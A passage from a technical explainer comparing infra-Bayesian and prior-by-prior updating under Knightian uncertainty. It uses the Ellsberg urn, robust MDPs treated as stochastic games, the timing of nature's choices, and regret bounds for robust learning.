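The last step rescales the set so that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1. Getting nothing after "not green" is currently worth 1/6, and getting 1 for certain is worth 1. Subtracting 1/6 and dividing by 5/6 gives 2/5 for red and 3/5 for blue, so the plan to bet on blue holds. These are the maximum likelihood values, because here the plan would have paid the best prize on green. If green pays 0, both constants are 0, and rescaling gives 2/3 for red and 1/3 for blue, so the plan to bet on red holds too.

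Because rescaling never changes a ranking, the infra-Bayesian update ranks options exactly as the 1993 formula does when h comes from the agent's plan. Infra-Bayesianism is new mainly in combining sets of probabilities with the theory of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. The a-measures help because an agent can update them repeatedly and can average over infradistributions as a Bayesian averages over hypotheses. The constants summarise the payoffs the agent has missed, so it doesn't have to remember each one, but at each update it must still know what its plan would have done on the branch it has just ruled out.

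### Where the two answers agree

The off-branch payoff matters only because the chance of green and the chance of winning after "not green" depend on the same unknown number. The rectangular hull removes that link, so the guaranteed chance of winning is 2/5 for red and 1/3 for blue, and red is better whatever green pays.

| Green pays | Original set: red, blue | Rectangular hull: red, blue |
|---|---|---|
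| 1 | 2/5, 3/5 | 2/5, 1/3 |
| 0 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/5, 1/3 |

On the hull, the table's rescaled infra-Bayesian values after "not green" equal the prior-by-prior values in both rows. Hanany and Klibanoff proved a similar result for their approach. When the set of priors is rectangular with respect to the news, the rules that keep as many priors as possible keep all of them, and so reduce to prior-by-prior updating. Plan-dependent updating thus extends Epstein and Schneider's model to sets of priors that the model excludes.

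### A first implementation

Almost all the work on infra-Bayesianism has been theoretical. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working agent. It stores only the extreme points of its infradistribution, because the minimum is always reached at one of them, and it picks the best policy from a finite list of candidates. Its designers can give some hypotheses ordinary prior weights and leave Knightian uncertainty over others. When the infradistribution had only one a-measure, and so no Knightian uncertainty, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

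The main test was a choice between two arms. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and otherwise the reward was 0. The agent did not know which arm was which. In "risky" worlds the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents assigned a probability to it. One kind of Bayesian agent always took the arm that looked best. The other used Thompson sampling: it drew a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acted as if it were true. The table shows regret, the expected reward an agent lost by not following the best policy for the true world.

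| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Bayesian's prior for risky | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, best-looking arm | 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, best-looking arm | 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 |
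| 1% | Bayesian, best-looking arm | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with an accurate prior when danger was common, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When danger was rare, its caution made its median regret about 100 times that of the simpler Bayesian agent.

In another test, the agent knew only that one arm paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change in every round, so past results did not help predict future ones. The agent always chose the second arm, which limits its regret to 0.3 per round, whereas always choosing the first could lead to a regret of 0.5. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have made the same choice. Their comparison agents put all their probability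 on one corner of the permitted range.

These experiments compare maxmin with expected utility and provide little evidence about updating. None includes a maxmin agent that updates prior by prior, so they cannot show what the off-branch constant contributes.

Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 10 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to leave a transparent box containing 1, and otherwise leaves the opaque box empty. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. It chose optimally, taking only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below. It could do this because it evaluates whole policies, and its beliefs about the boxes can depend on the policy. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the test involved no learning or Knightian uncertainty.

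The implementation covers only stateless problems, where an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. It can't yet handle a robust MDP or any other task in which a plan spans several states.

### Should unrealised outcomes count?

Many people find it odd that an agent should consider a payoff it can no longer get. If the ball is not green, a bet on green is worthless, and it seems irrational to base the choice between red and blue on that bet.

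Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, replies that this intuition comes from expected utility. Under the full independence condition, what happens on one branch can't affect the comparison of options on another, so it is harmless to ignore branches that can no longer occur. Anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices has dropped that condition, and consequentialism then loses much of its appeal. The learning investor in Knox's own model still ignores impossible outcomes when conditioning on the value of an unknown parameter, but not when conditioning on observed data.

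Suppose the agent plays many times with the same urn, replacing the ball after each draw, and green pays 1. If it always bets on blue after "not green", it wins on 60 of the 90 balls, however many are blue. If it always switches to red, it may win on only 45. An adviser choosing a policy for the agent would therefore tell it to stick to blue. This is a good argument when the agent's policy matters more than any single bet, as it usually does for the designer of a machine. It has less force for someone who faces the urn once and already knows that the ball is not green, because the guaranteed 2/3 chance of winning applied only before green was ruled out.

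Some theorists accept the reversals instead. Siniscalchi, whose work Hanany and Klibanoff discuss, studies agents that foresee their later preferences and plan around them, as the urn agent would if it paid to lock in its bet on blue. Pires defends prior-by-prior updating, arguing that a cautious agent should discard a prior only if it is sure the prior is wrong. The ambiguity-averse subjects in Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment were closer to this position than to plan-dependent updating.

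In *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) keep consequentialism and backward induction by dropping the assumption that the timing of news is irrelevant in itself. Their agent may value the same bet differently depending on whether it learns the result all at once or in stages.

Others, like Al-Najjar and Weinstein, would rather give up maxmin. A common Bayesian argument is that Knightian uncertainty is just limited knowledge. An agent may be unable to find a precise probability and may expect its estimate to change a lot, but it still has to act, so it should settle on its best guess. An agent that settles on 30 blue balls never reverses its preference in the urn example, because it is indifferent between red and blue both before and after the news. But unlike Ellsberg's subjects, it is also indifferent between the two bets in each of his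 pairs.

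## Where the answers part: when does nature choose?

The two answers agree whenever the set of priors is rectangular. They differ on whether the agent's set should be rectangular, which depends on what the agent assumes about nature. If nature fills the urn once, few blue balls always mean many green ones, and the agent can rely on that link. If nature can swap the urn after the agent hears "not green", the link disappears and the rectangular hull describes the problem correctly.

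Prior-by-prior updating first assumes that nature chooses once, then that it can choose again. When the agent plans to bet on blue, it evaluates the plan under the worst single urn. After learning that the ball is not green, it looks for the worst urn again, as if nature could make a second choice, and red now looks safer. A rectangular set of priors prevents this reversal by allowing the second choice from the start, while plan-dependent updating does so by keeping nature's first choice fixed.

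### Robust MDPs as stochastic games

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In each round, two players see the current state and each choose an action, and the two actions determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. In the zero-sum version, one player's gain is the other's loss. A robust MDP fits this description if nature is the second player and its actions are the transition probabilities in the uncertainty set. Satia and Lave noted the resemblance in 1973, in what Grand-Clément describes as the first paper on robust MDPs.

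For an sa-rectangular set, where nature chooses independently for each state and action, the agent and nature take turns. At state s the agent picks an action a, and the game moves to an intermediate state (s, a). There nature picks a distribution from the set for that pair, the agent collects the expected reward, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. One step of the robust MDP corresponds to two moves of the game, so each move is discounted by √γ and the rewards are rescaled to match.

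For a convex s-rectangular set, the agent and nature move simultaneously. At state s, the agent picks an action while nature picks a distribution over next states for every available action. The next state is drawn from the distribution nature picked for the agent's action.

The order of moves explains why randomising can help with an s-rectangular set but not with an sa-rectangular one. When the players take turns, nature sees which action the agent took before it chooses, even if the agent picked that action by tossing a coin. A mixture of actions then guarantees only the average of what the actions guarantee separately, which is never more than the best of those guarantees. In the simultaneous game, nature must choose before it knows how the coin landed, as in rock-paper-scissors. Grand-Clément shows that the agent needs to mix at most d + 1 actions if nature's options at a state vary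 in d independent directions. In the state "not green", only one number is unknown, so two bets are enough.

In Shapley's game, nature can react to the whole history, and each player sees the other's past choices, whereas in the robust MDP nature commits to one kernel before the process starts, and the agent sees only the states and its own actions. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, point out that researchers on robust MDPs have given this difference little attention. They show that it does not change the agent's best guarantee if the uncertainty set is compact, convex and s-rectangular. With discounted rewards, both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, so nature gains nothing by remembering the past. Nature's optimal strategy may randomise over kernels, but because the set is convex, it can commit to their average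 instead.

This equivalence relies on discounting. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that if the agent maximises its long-run average reward, an s-rectangular problem may have no optimal policy, or only ones that change over time.

Rectangularity can also follow from when nature chooses, without the modeller assuming it. Grand-Clément starts from any compact uncertainty set and lets nature choose from it again at every step. If nature chooses after seeing the state and the action, the agent can guarantee exactly what it could against the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the original. If nature sees the state but not yet the action, the guarantee equals the best that a policy depending only on the current state can achieve over the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original. In both cases, a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for the agent.

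### The urn under three timings

Let green pay 1, and suppose first that nature fills the urn once, with 30 red balls and between 15 and 45 blue ones. Planning to bet on blue then guarantees 2/3, as before, and no other plan, even a randomized one, guarantees as much.

Nature now fills a second urn under the same rule. The draw from the first urn settles only whether the ball is green. If it is not, someone draws from the second urn until a non-green ball comes up, and that ball decides the bet. Nature puts only 15 green balls in the first urn, so the agent wins at once with probability 1/6. Otherwise, the result depends on whether nature fills the second urn before or after it sees the bet.

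If nature fills the second urn beforehand, the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between red and blue and win half the time, whatever the urn contains. Its guarantee is 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2 = 7/12. Nature can prevent the agent from getting more than this by putting 30 blue balls in the second urn, which makes red and blue equally likely.

If nature fills the second urn after seeing the bet, it puts in 45 blue balls when the agent bets on red and 15 when the agent bets on blue. A bet on red then wins with probability 2/5 and a bet on blue with probability 1/3. The agent's best bet is red, which guarantees 1/6 + 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/2. The table gives the guarantee of each policy under each timing.

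| When nature chooses | Bet on blue | Toss a fair coin | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 2/3 | 7/12 | 1/2 |
| At each state, before seeing the bet | 4/9 | 7/12 | 1/2 |
| At each state, after seeing the bet | 4/9 | 17/36 | 1/2 |

The agent's best guarantee falls by 1/12 when nature can choose again, and by another 1/12 when nature can also see the bet. A bet on red guarantees 1/2 in every case, because an urn with 45 blue balls and 15 green ones is the worst urn for that bet at both steps. The worst case for a bet on blue combines few green balls at the first step with few blue balls at the second, and no single urn has both. Restricting nature to one choice therefore helps the agent only when the worst urn differs between steps.

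An agent that assumes the wrong timing loses guaranteed value in either case. If nature fills the urn only once, an agent that bets on red gives up 1/6 of guaranteed value. If nature can choose again, an agent that bets on blue guarantees only 4/9, when it could have had 7/12 or 1/2. An agent that doesn't know the timing has good reason to toss the coin, because its guarantee is then never more than 1/12 below the best available.

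The losses can be much larger than in the urn. Grand-Clément describes a process with two states and no decisions, which pays 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One kernel always sends it to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and nature may also use any average of the two. With γ = 0.9, the worst single kernel yields about 4.99. If nature can pick a new kernel at every step, it alternates between the two so the process never stays put, and the return is 0. Nature doesn't need to see the current state to do this, because it knows where it last sent the process.

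Nature is only a device for finding the worst case, so in practice the modeller must decide whether the same unknown quantity governs every step, which is the question the random walk raised. Parts from one batch with a constant but unknown failure rate are like an urn filled once, and a rectangular set would be too pessimistic for them. A failure rate that changes with the weather, the load and the operator is closer to an urn that nature can refill. Nature should also see the action only if something in the environment, such as a competitor, might respond to it.

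### Learning about a fixed unknown

If nature can't choose again, the agent may be able to find out what it chose. The earlier example with two kernels, which swap the effects of two actions, shows how much this can be worth. Rewards arrive only at every second step there, and the best policy that ignores the past, which picks an action at random every time, guarantees

γ / (2(1 − γ²))

The policy that learns from its first try guarantees

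γ(1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²))

This is 1 + γ² times as much, which gives the earlier figures of 2.37 and 4.29 when γ = 0.9. But Grand-Clément shows that if nature can choose between the kernels again on every visit, the agent can't use what it saw on the last visit to predict the next, and it can guarantee at most 2.37.

The uncertainty set in that example is s-rectangular but not convex. Learning can also help when the set is convex, provided the same unknown affects several states. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a process moves between two states. It goes next to the first state with unknown probability p, whatever its current state and whatever the agent does. At each step the agent bets on whether the process will stay or move. A correct bet on "stay" earns 0, a correct bet on "move" earns 1, and a wrong bet loses 1. If the agent ignores the past, its best policy is to bet on "stay" two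 thirds of the time, which guarantees about −3.33 when γ = 0.9. The agent can instead play this way for two steps, note which state the process entered first, and from then on bet that the process will go to that state. That guarantees about −2.66, although a single observation is weak evidence about p.

Such policies are hard to find. For a general convex uncertainty set, even computing the worst case of one given policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Grand-Clément presents a proof that uses a process moving along the links of a network. The agent makes no decisions and earns 1 whenever the process is at its starting point. Nature chooses the probabilities of the links, but the probabilities of moving into each point must add up to 1, just as those of moving out do. The process therefore returns to the start within n steps on average, where n is the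 number of points. Irregular return times only help the agent, so the worst possible outcome for the agent is a return after exactly n steps every time. Nature can achieve this only if some route visits every point once and then returns to the start. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a route exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general even against just two possible kernels, so convexity does not explain all of the difficulty. A robust MDP with a rectangular set, by contrast, can be solved with the robust Bellman equation, and a policy that depends only on the current state is enough. Even a modeller who believes the kernel is fixed but unknown may therefore prefer a rectangular set, and accept a lower guarantee because a computer can find it.

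### Between the two extremes

Some researchers have looked for uncertainty sets that link states while keeping the problem tractable. Goyal and Grand-Clément studied sets in which every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors. The same factor can appear in many states, so nature can't choose each state's transitions independently.

In his 2026 notes, Grand-Clément shows that this apparent middle course gives the agent less than one might hope. The method is tractable if rewards depend only on the current state and action. Nature then chooses every factor to lead to states of low value, wherever the factor appears, so its choices at different states never conflict. As a result, the agent's best guarantee is the same as for the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the original. The original set may describe the world more accurately than the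 larger one, but it does not make the agent's plan any less cautious. If rewards also depend on the next state, as they do in the betting example with p, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor.

Another model, called "lightning does not strike twice", lets nature depart from a reference kernel at most k times. Adding a counter to the state turns the problem into a turn-based game that existing methods can solve. But both players must be able to observe the counter, and Grand-Clément questions whether the agent could. An agent who sees only the resulting states often can't tell which distribution they were drawn from.

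### How infra-Bayesianism covers both cases

Infra-Bayesianism can represent a nature that chooses only once or one that chooses again. Its version of a robust MDP is the crisp supra-MDP, which assigns a closed, convex set of ordinary probability distributions to each state and action. ("Supra" marks the version of the theory that uses losses instead of rewards.) Nature picks a distribution after the agent acts, and its choice may depend on the whole history. An agent that models the urn this way bets on red and guarantees 1/2.

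To represent a single fixed unknown, the theory uses a supra-POMDP, in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but doesn't see the state itself. If the number of blue balls is part of the hidden state, nature chooses it at the start, it never changes, and ordinary chance governs the draw. The agent then bets on blue and guarantees 2/3. The same construction works for any set of possible environments, with the environment itself as part of the hidden state. A single model can also fix some unknowns at the start and let nature choose others again at every step. Planning is still hard, because hidden states make it hard even when the agent knows every probability.

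An agent in the real world may need a model in which nature chooses more than once. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot that can predict its own movements with fixed probabilities but can only put bounds on its predictions of how people will behave. People may also react to what the robot did earlier, so the framework lets nature choose again in every round and take the past into account.

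The agent can still learn against such a nature, because it may not know which limits nature obeys. Suppose the agent bets on the urn over many rounds. It considers a separate hypothesis for each allowed composition, under which the urn always has that composition, and one more under which nature refills the urn before each round. Appel and Kosoy measure regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and what it could have guaranteed had it known the true hypothesis. If the urn always has 15 blue balls, an agent with low regret on all these hypotheses will eventually win about 5/6 of the time by betting on red. If nature refills the urn every round, the agent will still win at least about 2/3 of the time, which it can secure by betting on blue.

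Researchers have worked out how fast an agent can learn in robust MDPs that restart after a fixed number of steps. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the two main upper bounds on total regret are:

| Result | Bound on total regret | Efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
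| Tian and colleagues | H² × ∛(SAT²) | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | H × √(S³AT) | No |

Halving the average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes under the older bound and four times as many under the newer one. But the newer bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is lower only when T exceeds roughly S⁷A/H⁶. With 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, this threshold is about 20 episodes for 10 states and about 200 million for 100 states.

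Both results compare the agent with the best guarantee it could have had, not with the best policy in hindsight. Tian and colleagues showed that for some robust MDPs, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. There is an efficient algorithm whose regret grows only with √T, but it requires the agent to see which action nature took. Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural, since an agent normally sees an outcome and not the distribution behind it. They left open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret without it.
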